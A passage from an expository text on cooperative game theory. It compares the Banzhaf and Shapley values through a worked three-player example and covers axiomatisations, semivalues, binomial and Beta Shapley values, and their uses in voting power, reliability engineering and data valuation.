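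|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Banzhaf value | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 11.7% | 20.5% | 24.6% |

The Banzhaf value's concentration on mid-sized coalitions grows with the number of players. With 101 players, it puts about 96% of its weight on coalitions of 40 to 60 others, where the Shapley value puts about 21%. A player's contributions to very small or very large coalitions therefore hardly affect its Banzhaf value. The Shapley value instead weights individual coalitions unequally, and with eleven players it gives the empty coalition 252 times the weight of any particular coalition of five.

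### Why the values do not add up to v(N)

The project is worth 12, but its Banzhaf values add up to 15. Unanimity games show where the extra 3 comes from. In the unanimity game [T], where T has t members, a member adds 1 only if the other t − 1 members are all present. Each is present with probability 1/2, so the member's Banzhaf value is 1/2^(t−1), while the Shapley value is 1/t.

| Members of T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
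|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| Banzhaf value of each | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/512 |
| Banzhaf values added up | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 5/256 |

The Banzhaf value is additive, so a player's value in any game is the sum, over all sets T containing the player, of the dividend of T divided by 2^(t−1), where t is the number of players in T. Casajus and Takeng (2024), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, give this formula alongside Shapley's, which divides by t instead. For A in the project, the Banzhaf formula gives 12/2 + 12/2 − 12/4 = 9.

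The Banzhaf value thus distributes the dividends of pairs in full but only three quarters of a three-player dividend. In the project, it distributes all 24 of the two pairs' dividends but only −9 of the three-player dividend of −12, so the total exceeds v(N) by 3. In the three-player unanimity game, the three-player dividend is positive, so the total is 3/4, which is less than v(N) = 1. For three players, the Banzhaf total equals v(N) minus a quarter of the three-player dividend.

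In simple games the total is also the expected number of decisive players when everybody votes at random. In the project committee the eight divisions have 0, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1 decisive players, an average of 1.25, and multiplying by 12 gives 15.

Banzhaf values that total 15 cannot be used to divide 12. Haimanko reports a suggestion by the economist Alvin Roth that such a value can express how the players rate their own prospects, and that the Banzhaf value may suit players who are unduly pessimistic about their ability to bargain. This makes sense in the three-player unanimity game, where each player expects a quarter but would get a third from an equal split. The pessimism is harder to see in the project, where all three players have higher Banzhaf values than Shapley values. It concerns bargaining inside a group whose members are all indispensable. In the project the term for the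 whole group is a loss, so expecting a small share of it raises everyone's prospects.

### The absolute and the normalised index

The normalised Banzhaf index divides each player's index by the sum over all players, so that the results add up to 1. The unscaled ψ is called the absolute index. Banzhaf did not propose the normalisation himself, and Felsenthal and Machover say they do not know who did it first. They also admit to having misused the normalised index in earlier work.

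Their example has four people and a rule that a motion needs three yes votes to pass. At first the fourth person has no vote, so the other three must all agree. Each of them is decisive with probability 1/4 and has a normalised index of 1/3. Once the fourth person gets a vote, the first voter is decisive when exactly two of the other three vote yes, which has probability 3/8. The first voter's influence has risen by half, but the normalised index has fallen from 1/3 to 1/4, so comparing the normalised figures would wrongly suggest that the voter had lost power.

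Rescaling also removes the information that Coleman's measures add. In the project committee, the powers to prevent, the powers to initiate and the Banzhaf indices all normalise to 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The three measures always agree after rescaling, because each of Coleman's measures is the Banzhaf index multiplied by a number that is the same for every member. An analyst who has only the normalised figures cannot tell how easily the body acts, or whether a member's power lies mainly in blocking.

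Rescaling does more harm in games with money. Suppose three partners can earn 12, but only if all of them take part. Their Banzhaf values are 3 each, or 4 each when rescaled to add up to 12. A fourth person runs an unrelated shop that earns 12. If we treat the two businesses as one game, the Banzhaf values are 3, 3, 3 and 12, which add up to 21, although the businesses earn 24 together. Rescaling to 24 gives each partner about 3.43 and the shopkeeper about 13.71, which is more than the shop earns.

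No other rescaling could avoid this kind of result. The rescaled rule is efficient and symmetric and gives null players 0. By Shapley's theorem, the Shapley value is the only additive rule with these properties, and by Young's, it is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies marginalism. Any normalisation that keeps the Banzhaf ratios must therefore make a player's number depend on something besides what that player adds. Dubey and Shapley warned in 1979 that the common normalisation is "not as innocent as it seems" and preferred to divide the counts by 2^(n−1), which gives the absolute index.

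### The axioms

Dubey and Shapley derived the Banzhaf index from four axioms. One of them, the transfer axiom, replaces additivity, which doesn't suit voting games because adding two simple games can give a coalition a worth of 2, and a simple game allows only 0 or 1. Suppose A and B must both agree in one committee, and A and C must both agree in another. We can combine these into a committee that passes a motion if either original would, and a second that passes it only if both would. The transfer axiom requires a player's values in the two new committees to have the same sum as the player's values in the two originals. Here the "either" committee is the project, which needs A and at least one of B and C, and the "both" committee is the unanimity game of all three. B's value is 1/4 in each of the new committees, and 1/2 and 0 in the originals, so both sums are 1/2.

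Their other axioms cover null players, symmetry and the total. The total axiom requires the players' values to add up to the total number of cases in which a player is decisive, on whatever scale the index uses. It takes the place of the Shapley value's efficiency axiom, but it is a weak argument for the rule, since anyone who accepts it has already decided to count decisive cases.

Lehrer's *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988) replaced the axiom about the total with one about mergers. Two merged players take part only together, so the game has one player fewer and the merged player brings whatever the two bring jointly. The axiom requires the merged player to receive at least as much as the two received in total when separate. For additive rules on all games, this inequality becomes an equality, because if a pair gained by merging in a game v, an additive rule would make the same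 pair lose by merging in −v, the game with the sign of every worth reversed, and the axiom forbids that.

This equality is called 2-efficiency. When two players merge into one, the merged player receives the sum of what the two received separately. We can prove that the Banzhaf value has this property in a unanimity game [T] by checking three cases.

- If both players belong to T, each has 1/2^(t−1), which makes 1/2^(t−2) together. After the merger T has t − 1 members, and each of them, including the merged player, has 1/2^(t−2).
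- If only one belongs to T, that player has 1/2^(t−1) and the other has 0. The merger leaves the size of T unchanged, so the merged player has 1/2^(t−1).
- If neither belongs to T, all the amounts are 0.

Every game is a sum of multiples of unanimity games, and merging two players in a game merges them in each of these unanimity games, so by additivity the property extends from unanimity games to all games. The Shapley value lacks this property even in unanimity games. In the unanimity game on a coalition T of t players, two members of T have a combined value of 2/t before merging and 1/(t − 1) afterwards, and these are equal only when t is 2. In a three-player unanimity game, for example, merging reduces a pair's combined value from 2/3 to 1/2.

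A more direct proof shows why the coin toss matters. When i and j join a coalition together, we can count i as arriving first and j second, or the reverse. Averaging the two orders credits i with half of what i adds without j and half of what i adds with j. The Banzhaf value gives i this same average because j is present half the time.

In the project, two conditions are enough to determine every player's value. The rule must be 2-efficient, and it must treat two-player games in the standard way, giving each player their worth alone plus half the surplus. If A and B merge, they can earn 12 without C, and C adds nothing, so A and B must have 12 between them. The same goes for A and C. If B and C merge, the merged player and A need each other and split the 12 equally, so B and C must have 6 between them. The only values that fit are 9 for A and 3 each for B and C, which total 15. Lehrer proved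 that the Banzhaf value is the only rule for all games that satisfies both conditions. The conditions do not determine how a merger affects the other players, and A drops from 9 to 6 when B and C merge.

Nowak's *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom* (1997) characterises the Banzhaf value without additivity, as Young had done for the Shapley value. It uses symmetry, marginalism, 2-efficiency and the dummy player axiom, under which a player who adds the same amount to every coalition receives that amount. The proof first determines the value on unanimity games by induction on the size of the set T. If T has one member, that member receives 1 by the dummy player axiom. If each member of a set of k receives 1/2^(k−1), then merging two members of a set of k + 1 shows, by 2-efficiency, that the two together receive 1/2^(k−1), and by symmetry each receives half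 of that.

Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, then proved that two of these axioms are unnecessary, because the dummy player axiom and 2-efficiency are enough on their own. He also withdrew his earlier claim that a similar list had no redundant axioms.

Symmetry can be dropped, which is surprising because neither of the two remaining axioms refers to equal treatment. In the simplest case, three players earn 1 only if all of them take part, and a rule gives them x, y and z. If the third merges into the first, a two-player unanimity game remains in which the first receives x + z. Merging the third into the second gives the same game, in which the second receives y + z. If these two players then merge, the single remaining player earns 1 alone and must receive 1, so x + y + 2z = 1. Because players can merge in any order, the same argument gives x + 2y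 + z = 1 and 2x + y + z = 1, and the three equations force x = y = z = 1/4.

Neither axiom can be dropped as well. A rule that gives everybody 0 is 2-efficient, and the Shapley value satisfies the dummy player axiom.

Owen's 1978 characterisation, one of the earliest, concerns two-stage votes rather than mergers. Haimanko calls its main axiom the composition property. Suppose two people and the delegate of a three-member district decide by majority, and the district also instructs its delegate by majority. A district member is decisive within the district half the time, and the delegate is decisive in the final vote half the time. The member's Banzhaf index in the combined system is the product, 1/4. For the Shapley value, the product is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but a district member's value in the combined system is 2/15. Multiplying works for the Banzhaf index because the two events are independent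 when everyone votes by coin toss.

### Where the two rules agree, and where they reverse a ranking

The divisors t and 2^(t−1) are equal for sets of one or two players. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are therefore equal for every player in any game where all larger sets have zero dividends. This holds, for example, in a firm of any size whose output is the sum of what its employees produce alone and in pairs.

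Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value also satisfies Myerson's balanced contributions, which requires that any two players lose the same amount if the other leaves. In the project, A falls from 9 to 6 if B leaves, and B falls from 3 to 0 if A leaves, so each loses 3. Fairness between pairs of players therefore supports both rules, and efficiency is needed to single out Shapley's.

With three players, the Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ, but they always rank the players the same way. They differ only in the share of the three-player dividend they give each player, and that difference is one twelfth of the dividend for everyone. In the project, this adds 1 to each player's value, so 8, 2 and 2 become 9, 3 and 3.

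The Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank two players in opposite orders in a game with only four players. Suppose Z, an engineer, can earn 6 jointly with X on one job and 10 jointly with Y and W on another, and there is no other way to earn anything. The dividends are 6 for XZ and 10 for YZW, so the grand coalition is worth 16.

| | X | Y | Z | W | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3 | 3.33 | 6.33 | 3.33 | 16 |
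| Banzhaf value | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 13.5 |

X receives 6/2 = 3 under both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Y receives 10/3 ≈ 3.33 under the Shapley value, which ranks it above X, but 10/4 = 2.5 under the Banzhaf value, which ranks it below X.

The reason lies in the size profiles, which are (0, 2, 4, 6) for X and (0, 0, 3.33, 10) for Y. Y is worth much more than X when everybody else is there and less when only one or two of them are, and the largest group has a weight of 1/4 under the Shapley value but only 1/8 under the Banzhaf value. If both jobs are certain to go ahead and the four people have 16 to share, it seems right for Y to get more than X, because Y took an equal part in the larger job. If it is uncertain who will turn up, it matters that X needs only one other person to be useful and Y needs two. An organiser who can keep only one of them, and who expects the others to appear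 about half the time, should keep X.

The gap between the Shapley and Banzhaf values widens quickly as the group grows. If a ten-person team has a joint surplus of 100, each member has a Shapley value of 10 from it and a Banzhaf value of about 0.2. Someone who produces 1 alone would rank far below a team member by Shapley value but well above one by Banzhaf value.

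## Semivalues: every rule that weights coalitions by size

The Shapley and Banzhaf values differ only in their size weights, but nothing so far explains why a theorist should choose between only these two. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) asked which rules satisfy Shapley's other axioms when efficiency is not required, and called them semivalues. They wanted rules that describe a player's prospects in a game, and considered efficiency a natural requirement only for fair division. Neyman had worked on the question separately from Dubey and Weber, and the paper, published in a journal in 1981, contains the results they had in common.

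### The axioms that remain

A semivalue satisfies four axioms.

- Linearity: the rule is additive, and doubling every worth doubles every value.
- Symmetry: renaming the players renames their values and changes nothing else.
- Monotonicity: if no player ever lowers a coalition's worth by joining it, no player's value is negative.
- Projection: if every coalition is worth the sum of what its members earn alone, each player receives what they earn alone.

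The null player axiom is not on the list because it follows from the other axioms. Suppose A and B can earn 12 together but nothing apart, and D adds nothing. In a companion game, a coalition earns 12 if it contains A or B. If we add the two games, A and B are each worth 12 alone and 24 together, so projection gives D 0 in the sum. Monotonicity rules out a negative value for D in either game, so D must get 0 in both. A similar companion exists for every unanimity game, and linearity extends the result to null players in all games.

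### Rules for a fixed group

Dubey and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of n players, the semivalues are exactly the weighted averages of the size profile, with non-negative size weights α_0 to α_(n−1) that add up to 1.

The proof starts with the unanimity game on a set of t players, where the axioms give 0 to everybody outside the set and the same amount, m_t, to each member. By linearity, the n numbers m_1 to m_n determine the rule for all games. There are also n elementary rules, one for each coalition size, which give a player their average marginal contribution to coalitions of that size. No elementary rule is a linear combination of the others, so every rule that satisfies the axioms is a linear combination of these n rules.

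This still allows negative weights and weights that don't sum to 1. If A earns 1 alone and nobody else adds anything, A's average contribution is 1 at every size, so A's value is the sum of the weights, and projection requires that value to be 1. Monotonicity rules out negative weights. If a coalition is worth 1 when it has more than c members and 0 otherwise, a player changes the worth only by joining exactly c others. Every player's value is therefore α_c, the weight at size c, which monotonicity requires to be at least 0.

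With three players, any three non-negative weights that add up to 1 define a semivalue. For example, the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give A 10.8 in the project and each helper 4.8.

### Rules for groups of every size

A rule for three-player games does not determine the values in four-player games. Dubey and colleagues wanted rules that cover all finite games, with players drawn from an infinite population. We can describe the project as a game between A, B and C, or add the bystander D as a fourth player, and the values should be the same either way. Each coalition's weight in the three-player game must therefore equal the sum of two weights in the four-player game, the weight of that coalition and the weight of that coalition plus D.

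Some three-player rules cannot meet this condition. *The Problem of Ranking Players* (Bernardi, 2018) describes a family of them that includes the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. In the three-player game, B's weight is 0.1 on the empty coalition, 0.4 on A, 0.4 on C, and 0.1 on A and C together. When D joins, the 0.4 on A must be split between A alone and A with D. But A alone must have the same weight as D alone, which comes out of the 0.1 on the empty coalition. A with D must have the same weight as A with C, which comes out of the 0.1 on A and C together. The two parts therefore add up to at most 0.2, not 0.4.

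The amounts m_t lead to a general test. Adding bystanders to a group does not change m_t, and these amounts determine every coalition's weight. In a three-player game, the weight on both other players together is m_3, the weight on one particular other player is m_2 − m_3, and the weight on the empty coalition is 1 − 2m_2 + m_3. Larger groups produce longer sums of this kind. No weight may be negative, and a sequence that meets this condition for groups of every size is called completely monotonic.

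According to a classical theorem, a sequence that starts at 1 is completely monotonic exactly when its terms are the moments of a probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. In other words, there is a random number p between 0 and 1 such that m_t is the average of p^(t−1) for every t. The moments also determine the distribution. Dubey and colleagues conclude that each semivalue for all finite games corresponds to exactly one probability distribution on [0, 1], and each such distribution gives a semivalue. In an n-player game, the weight of any particular coalition of s others is

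average of p^s × (1 − p)^(n−1−s)

The failed rule above has m_2 = 0.5 and m_3 = 0.1. These would have to be the averages of p and p², but the average of p² can't be smaller than the square of the average of p, which is 0.25 here. The Banzhaf value, with m_2 = 1/2 and m_3 = 1/4, is exactly at this limit. In a three-player game, a semivalue that is defined for any number of players can put at most half its weight on the middle coalition size.

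### Where p comes from

Another proof by Dubey and colleagues gives p a probabilistic meaning. For any player i, the weights on the coalitions that i could join are non-negative and add up to 1, so each weight can be read as the probability that exactly those other players are present. The bystander condition makes the probabilities for larger and smaller groups agree, so they describe the presence or absence of infinitely many players. Symmetry makes this infinite sequence exchangeable, so the probability of any pattern depends only on how many players are present and absent in it. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of this kind behaves like repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is random, and p is that bias.

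Every semivalue is therefore an average of player i's marginal contributions, with p drawn from a distribution and, once p is drawn, each other player present independently with probability p. For the Banzhaf value, p is always 1/2, and for the Shapley value, p is uniform between 0 and 1. The two simple measures that failed at the start are also semivalues, with p = 0 for a player's worth alone and p = 1 for the leave-one-out value.

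The other players' presence is independent only once we know p. If p is uncertain, one player's presence is evidence that p is high and that others are present too. Each other player is present half the time under both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. But given that one of them is present, another is present with probability 2/3 under the Shapley value and still 1/2 under the Banzhaf value. One player's presence can never make another's less likely, but the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 would require that. They usually leave B with exactly one of the other two players, which is possible in a group of three but not among infinitely many interchangeable players.

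Bernardi also concludes that if p has any chance of lying strictly between 0 and 1, every coalition has a positive weight. A semivalue that ignores coalitions of some size must therefore be a player's worth alone, the leave-one-out value or a mixture of the two. For example, a rule that counts only coalitions of about half the players cannot work consistently for every group size.

### The project again

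For a given p, A adds 12 unless both helpers are absent, which happens with probability (1 − p)², so A's expected contribution is 12(2p − p²). B adds 12 only if A is present and C is absent, so B's expected contribution is 12p(1 − p), and C's is the same.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (worth alone) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p = 1/3 | 6.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 12 |
| p = 1/2 (Banzhaf) | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
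| p = 3/4 | 11.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 15.75 |
| p = 1 (leave-one-out) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| p uniform (Shapley) | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The last row comes from integrating over p from 0 to 1. The average of 2p is 1, and the average of p² is 1/3, so A gets 12 × (1 − 1/3) = 8. Each helper gets 12 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 2.

Three of these rules distribute exactly 12 here, but for p = 1/3 and p = 1 that is a coincidence. If the project needed all three people, p = 1/3 would give each of them 12 × 1/9, for a total of 4, and leave-one-out would give each of them 12, for a total of 36. Efficiency requires shares that add up to the game's value in every unanimity game, so m_t, the average of p^(t−1), must be 1/t for every t. Only the uniform distribution on [0, 1] has these moments, so the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue.

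Singling out the uniform distribution requires groups of every size. Bernardi starts from the Shapley weights for four players but extends them to five players differently from the Shapley value. The resulting rule mixes one sixth of the worth alone, one sixth of the leave-one-out value and two thirds of the Banzhaf value. In the project, it gives A 0 + 2 + 6 = 8 and each helper 2. These are the weights of Simpson's rule, a standard formula for integrals that uses only the two ends and the middle of the interval and is exact for cubic polynomials. The mixture therefore matches the Shapley value in every game of up to four players, where a player's expected contribution is a polynomial in p of degree at most three. With five players the mixture can differ from the Shapley value. In the five-player unanimity game, it gives each member 5/24 instead of 1/5.

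The same reasoning explains why the Shapley and Banzhaf values ranked X and Y in opposite orders in the four-player game with the engineer Z. X needs only Z, so X's expected contribution is 6p. Y needs both Z and W, so Y's is 10p². For a fixed p, X is ahead whenever p is below 0.6, which includes the Banzhaf value's 1/2. Under the Shapley value, p also averages 1/2, but p² averages 1/3 rather than 1/4, which puts Y ahead.

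Some rankings are the same under every semivalue. Bubboloni and Moretti (2026), in *Comparison games and ranking of players*, prove that the gap between two players' values is a weighted sum of differences, one for each coalition that contains neither player. Each difference is the coalition's worth with the first player added minus its worth with the second added. The weights are never negative, so if adding the first player is always worth at least as much as adding the second, no semivalue ranks the first player lower. For example, if a game has players A, B and C, where A and B are each worth 0 alone, A and C together are worth 12, and B and C together are worth 0, no semivalue ranks B above A.

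### Large groups

In very large groups of small players, a coalition that each player joins independently with probability p is almost a perfect sample of the whole group, containing a share p of every kind of player. A semivalue averages what one more player adds over the values of p. For example, if output equals the cube of the share of players attending, it rises at the rate 3p². The Shapley values add up to the average of this rate over all p from 0 to 1, which is 1, while the Banzhaf values add up to the rate at p = 1/2, which is 3/4.

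*Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) surveys the theory for a continuum of players. The Banzhaf value is hard to extend to such games. Dubey and colleagues prove that, on an important space of them, the distribution of p must have a bounded density, which rules out putting all the probability on a single point. Haimanko explains that the Banzhaf value needs the rate of change exactly at 1/2, which may not exist for some games in this space. He instead extends the Banzhaf value to a different space of games, where the rate always exists and some players may be large enough to matter individually.

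### Can everybody arrive in the middle?

Dubey and colleagues also restate their theorem in terms of arrival times. Player i's arrival time is drawn from the distribution that defines the semivalue, and all the other players arrive at independent, uniformly random times between 0 and 1. Player i receives its marginal contribution to the players already there. If i arrives at time p, each other player has arrived with probability p. Player i's arrival time is also uniform for the Shapley value, and it is always 1/2 for the Banzhaf value.

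Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, takes this distribution to be a player's belief about when they will join. Under the Banzhaf value, each player expects to join near the middle and the others to arrive at random times. A, B and C cannot all be right. Weber objects to normalising the Banzhaf index because adding probabilities from different players' incompatible beliefs is like "adding apples and oranges". The Shapley value is the only semivalue whose values add up to 1 in every simple game with a winning coalition.

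Weber illustrates the problem with an assembly that has 100 votes and a quota of 55. Three large voters have 40, 30 and 20 votes, and many tiny voters share the other 10. We can move a small amount of weight between the largest voter and the tiny ones and let the number of tiny voters grow. The limits for the largest voter are as follows.

| Largest voter's weight | Absolute Banzhaf index | Normalised index |
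|---|---|---|
| slightly above 40 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| exactly 40 | 5/8 | 0 |
| slightly below 40 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Usually, about half of the tiny voters' weight, or 5 votes, will be in favour. If the largest voter has exactly 40 votes, the other two large voters have 50 in total, so with half the tiny voters they are right at the quota. Each tiny voter then has a small chance of being decisive, but their indices add up to an ever larger total as their number grows, and dividing by this total pushes the large voters' shares towards 0. If the largest voter has slightly more than 40 votes, the other two fall just short without it, so it is in the same position as A in the project committee. If it has slightly fewer, any two of the three large voters can win. A voter with exactly 40 votes could therefore raise its normalised index from 0 to 1/3 by giving votes away.

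Weber concludes that nobody should use the Banzhaf value, or any semivalue except Shapley's, to measure power in weighted voting, but the example does not support so strong a conclusion. The absolute index falls steadily as the largest voter loses weight, as it should, and only the normalised index behaves strangely. The charge of inconsistent beliefs also depends on reading p as an arrival time. If p is instead the probability that each voter says yes, one model covers everybody. All the voters can agree that each of them votes yes with probability 1/2, and their chances of being decisive follow from that. Those chances need not add up to 1, but that does not mean any voter is mistaken.

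### Simple games and rules without symmetry

Linearity does not suit voting games, so Weber instead requires the value to be a sum of fixed amounts, one for each winning coalition and one for each losing coalition. Carreras, Freixas and Puente (2003), in *Semivalues as power indices*, use the transfer axiom that Dubey and Shapley had used for the Banzhaf index, and also arrive at weights that depend only on coalition size.

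Einy (1987), in *Semivalues of Simple Games*, showed that every semivalue on simple (voting) games extends in exactly one way to a semivalue on all games, so the same formula holds for both. The extension is unique because semivalues are linear and unanimity games, which are themselves simple games, span the space of all games. Einy also derived a formula that uses only the minimal winning coalitions, which lose if any member leaves. In the project committee these are AB and AC. A coalition wins if it contains either of them, so the game is [AB] + [AC] − [ABC]. Every semivalue therefore gives 2m_2 − m_3 to A and m_2 − m_3 to each helper.

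Symmetry is the other axiom that one might drop. *Probabilistic values for games* (Weber, 1988) does this for a fixed set of players and traces what each of Shapley's axioms contributes. This leaves the class of probabilistic values, under which each player has their own probability distribution over the coalitions they might join and receives their expected marginal contribution. For example, B might think it likely that A is already in the coalition, while C might expect to start alone. All these rules satisfy linearity, monotonicity and the dummy player axiom, according to the summary of the result in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024).

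Restoring symmetry gives the semivalues for that set of players. Restoring efficiency instead gives the random-order values, which average over orders of arrival that need not be equally likely. The seniority rule, which uses a single fixed order, is an example. Only the Shapley value belongs to both classes. A later section covers rules whose weights depend on who the players are.

### What no semivalue can detect

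In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recall a result that extends the curve fitting described for the Banzhaf value to all semivalues. An additive formula predicts each coalition's worth as a constant plus an amount for each member, with these numbers chosen to minimise the squared errors, weighted by coalition size. For any semivalue, there are weights that make each player's value equal their fitted amount plus a term that is the same for every player. Semivalues therefore rank players in the same order as the fitted amounts, even in games that are far from additive.

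For any semivalue, a player's value is m_1 times the player's own dividend, plus m_2 times the total dividend of all pairs that include the player, and so on for larger coalitions. Fried (2026) uses this in *What Semivalues Cannot See* to show what we would learn about a game from knowing every semivalue of every player. For each player and each coalition size, we would learn the total dividend of the coalitions of that size that include the player, and nothing else.

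Suppose A and B can earn 10 as a team, and so can C and D. In a second game, the teams are A with C and B with D. Each player belongs to one productive pair in both games, so every semivalue gives everybody 10 × m_2 in both. Semivalues therefore can't show which pairs to keep together, which matters to someone who has to send two of the players away on a job. Such examples need at least four players. Each player's totals by coalition size determine a three-player game, but with ten players they provide only 91 of the 1,023 independent numbers needed to describe the game.

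This may matter less in practice than the count suggests. Fried measures how much of a game the semivalues can capture and finds scores between 0.90 and 1.00 for classical applications such as sharing airport landing fees or dividing a bankrupt estate. A random game scores 0.089. Fried argues that the Shapley value did well in these applications because they were unrepresentative, with little depending on who works with whom. Fried also searched all 7,579 simple games with five voters and found voting rules that have the same values under every semivalue but remain different even if the voters are renamed. None was a weighted voting rule.

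Li and colleagues attribute a related failure to linearity. They judge a ranking by adding players to a group in ranked order and summing the group's worth after each addition. In one pair of four-player games, the Shapley ranking gives the best possible order in each game but the worst possible order in the sum of the two games. They found the pair instantly by random search. The worths in these games jump between −10 and 9 with no pattern, so the example proves that the failure can happen, but not that it is common in games people care about. The failure also doesn't matter when the players share a payoff, because nobody then adds players in order of their values.

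## Families with an adjustable size weight: binomial, Beta and Coleman-Shapley values

Any probability distribution for p defines a semivalue, so a user who gives up efficiency has infinitely many to choose from. In practice, people choose from families with one or two parameters. The binomial semivalues fix p at a chosen value, with p = 1/2 giving the Banzhaf value. The Beta Shapley values draw p from a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, and the Coleman-Shapley values draw it uniformly between 0 and a chosen limit. Both of these families include the Shapley value.

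### Binomial semivalues

For a fixed p between 0 and 1, the binomial semivalue of player i is

b_i(v) = sum over all S without i of p^s × (1 − p)^(n−1−s) × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where s is the number of players in S. It is i's expected marginal contribution when each other player is present independently with probability p. The total weight on coalitions of c others equals the probability of c heads in n − 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. These probabilities form the binomial distribution, which gives the family its name. They cluster around p × (n − 1) others, so in a large group choosing p amounts to choosing the coalition size that matters. With 101 players and p = 0.2, more than 95% of the weight falls on coalitions of 12 to 28 others.

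Several groups of researchers arrived at these rules separately. Carreras and Puente, in *Cooperation Tendencies and Evaluation of Games*, credit the binomial semivalues to a 2002 paper by Freixas and Puente, which also introduced a version with a separate probability for each player. Machine-learning researchers call the same rules weighted Banzhaf values. Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, trace that name to work from 2010 and 2011 on approximating functions.

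The underlying idea is older and comes from Owen, who introduced the multilinear extension of a game in 1972. A game gives a worth only when each player is fully in or fully out. The extension fills in the cases between by letting each player take part with some probability and computing the expected worth. If A, B and C join the project independently with probabilities a, b and c, the expected worth is

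F(a, b, c) = 12ab + 12ac − 12abc

The formula follows from the dividends, because the unanimity game [AB] is worth 1 exactly when A and B both turn up, which has probability ab. The derivative of F with respect to a is 12(b + c − bc), which is A's expected marginal contribution, since A adds 12 unless both helpers are absent. When all the probabilities equal p, A receives 12(2p − p²) and each helper receives 12p(1 − p), as tabulated earlier for several values of p.

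A's own probability a does not appear in A's rate, because a binomial semivalue depends on how likely the others are to take part and assumes that the player being valued does. If A also takes part with probability p, A's expected contribution is p times the binomial semivalue. This is also the expected worth that the group would lose if A were certain to stay away. At p = 1/3, for example, A's value is 6.67, but the group's expected loss without A is 2.22.

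The extension also explains why the binomial values rarely add up to v(N). If everybody joins with the same probability p, the project's expected worth is 24p² − 12p³, which rises from 0 to 12 as p goes from 0 to 1. The three binomial values add up to the slope of this curve at p, which is 48p − 36p². The slope's average between p = 0 and p = 1 is 12, the sum of the Shapley values. At a single p, the slope can be anything from 0 to 16, with the maximum at p = 2/3.

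Marichal and Mathonet extend their least-squares fit for the Banzhaf value, which weights every squared error equally. They instead weight each squared error by the probability that exactly that coalition forms when every player joins independently with probability p, and the fitted amounts are then the binomial semivalues. An organiser who recruits each person independently with probability 0.8 and compares average results with and without B is therefore estimating B's binomial value at p = 0.8.

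### The two ends of the range, and a use in engineering

The binomial semivalue equals a player's worth alone at p = 0 and the leave-one-out value at p = 1, the two measures that failed on the project. Moving p slightly away from either end fixes much of the problem. At p = 0.9 each helper gets 12 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.08, because there is a one in ten chance that the other helper is missing, while a bystander still gets 0. So a user who mainly cares about what each person adds to a nearly complete team can choose p close to 1 and still tell a redundant helper from a useless one.

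Engineers use the same calculation to find which part of a machine matters most. Suppose a machine needs a motor A and at least one of two pumps, B and C, and each part works independently with probability p. The players are the parts, and a coalition is worth 1 if the machine runs when exactly those parts work. The multilinear extension gives the probability that the machine runs. The rate at which this probability rises as one part becomes more reliable is called the part's Birnbaum importance, after the statistician Zygmunt Birnbaum, who proposed it in the late 1960s. It equals the part's binomial semivalue. With p = 0.9 the machine runs 89.1% of the time. The motor's importance is 0.99 and each pump's is 0.09, so making the motor one percentage point more reliable helps eleven times as much as doing the same for a pump. With p = 0.1 the figures are 0.19 and 0.09, and the ratio is only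 about two to one, because the other pump rarely works as a backup.

In this setting p is a measurable property of the parts. Carreras and Puente give it a similar meaning for people, as a player's general tendency to form coalitions, and they prefer a separate tendency for each player because a single shared value allows only a limited analysis. But a country's tendency to join coalitions is much harder to measure than a pump's failure rate, and it may change with the issue and with who else has joined. It is also doubtful that political allies turn up independently, though the assumption is natural for pumps from different batches.

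### What singles out a fixed p

Li and Yu start from linearity, symmetry, monotonicity, the dummy player axiom and consistency, which is another name for the bystander condition. These five axioms characterise the semivalues as a whole, so they do not single out a fixed p.

A semivalue must be binomial if it gives each member of a three-player unanimity game the square of what it gives each member of a two-player unanimity game. The three-player amount is the average of p² and the two-player amount is the average of p, where p is the chance that a given partner is present. The average of p² equals the square of the average of p only if p never varies, which makes the semivalue binomial. The Shapley value fails the condition because it gives 1/3 in the three-player game, while the square of its two-player amount is 1/4. The condition means that one partner's presence carries no information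 about another's, which is a substantive claim about the players and has little to do with fairness.

### Beta Shapley values

Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, proposed a family of values for cases where p is uncertain. The family was meant for data valuation, where the players are training examples and a coalition's worth is the performance of a model trained on those examples. They expected contributions to small training sets to be more informative than contributions to large ones, where a single example changes little and noise hides the difference. They therefore dropped efficiency, which they consider inessential for ranking examples, and looked for a distribution of p that could favour small coalitions. They chose the Beta distribution because its weights have a closed formula, whereas other distributions may require an integral for every coalition size.

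For positive parameters (α, β), the probability density of p is proportional to p^(β−1) × (1 − p)^(α−1). Each coalition of s others has the weight

[β(β+1)...(β+s−1) × α(α+1)...(α+n−2−s)] ÷ [(α+β)(α+β+1)...(α+β+n−2)]

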